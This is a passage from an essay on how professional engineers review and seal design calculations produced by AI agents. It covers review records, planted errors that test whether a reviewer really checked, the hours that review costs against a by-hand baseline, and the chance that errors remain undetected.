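Good records let an outsider see what a reviewer examined. Under Tennessee's procedure, the checker highlights each correct item in yellow and writes corrections in red. The designer then marks agreement or disagreement in green, and everyone signs and dates their part. LADOTD's *Final Calculation Book Checklist*, from Louisiana's transportation department, puts the engineer's seal in the same book as the design criteria, the hydraulic report and the quality certificates. A reviewer could still highlight 400 results without thinking, but marking a deliberately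 planted error as correct would expose that.

The engineer's power to refuse causes no difficulty until the engineer uses it, and the engineer cannot secure it without the firm's help. In this case, the firm would have to tell the town at the start that the agents' finishing date is not the delivery date. Otherwise the engineer would have to choose on Friday between sealing unread work and breaking the firm's promise.

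### The cost in speed

To meet all seven conditions, the engineer needs 86 hours: 12 for decisions, 70 for review, two for planted errors and two for records. The second engineer needs 70 hours. National Highways allows design and checking at the same time, so the town could have its design in a little over two weeks. The two engineers would work 156 hours in total, plus any time for queries and corrections, which could also delay the design. Faster agents would hardly help, because the engineer would still need 86 hours even if the agents finished in a day.

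The agents would still save a great deal of time. If an engineer took an hour to do each calculation and eight hours to prepare each sheet, the design would take 880 hours by hand, and an independent check would bring that to 950. With agents, and all seven conditions met, it would take about a sixth of that. The saving depends heavily on the six minutes allowed for checking each calculation. If a proper check took 15 minutes, the two engineers would need 279 hours, still less than a third of the time needed by hand.

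Even this design would probably contain an error. If the two engineers each spot half of the errors, they have only a 32% chance of finding all four between them. The signature can still be honest, because the Florida Administrative Code defines an engineer's certification as a statement about work done to accepted standards, not a guarantee. The engineer should spend any extra time where a remaining error would do the most harm. A third independent check of the 60 critical calculations would take six hours and cut the chance that one of them is still wrong from about 14% to about 7%.
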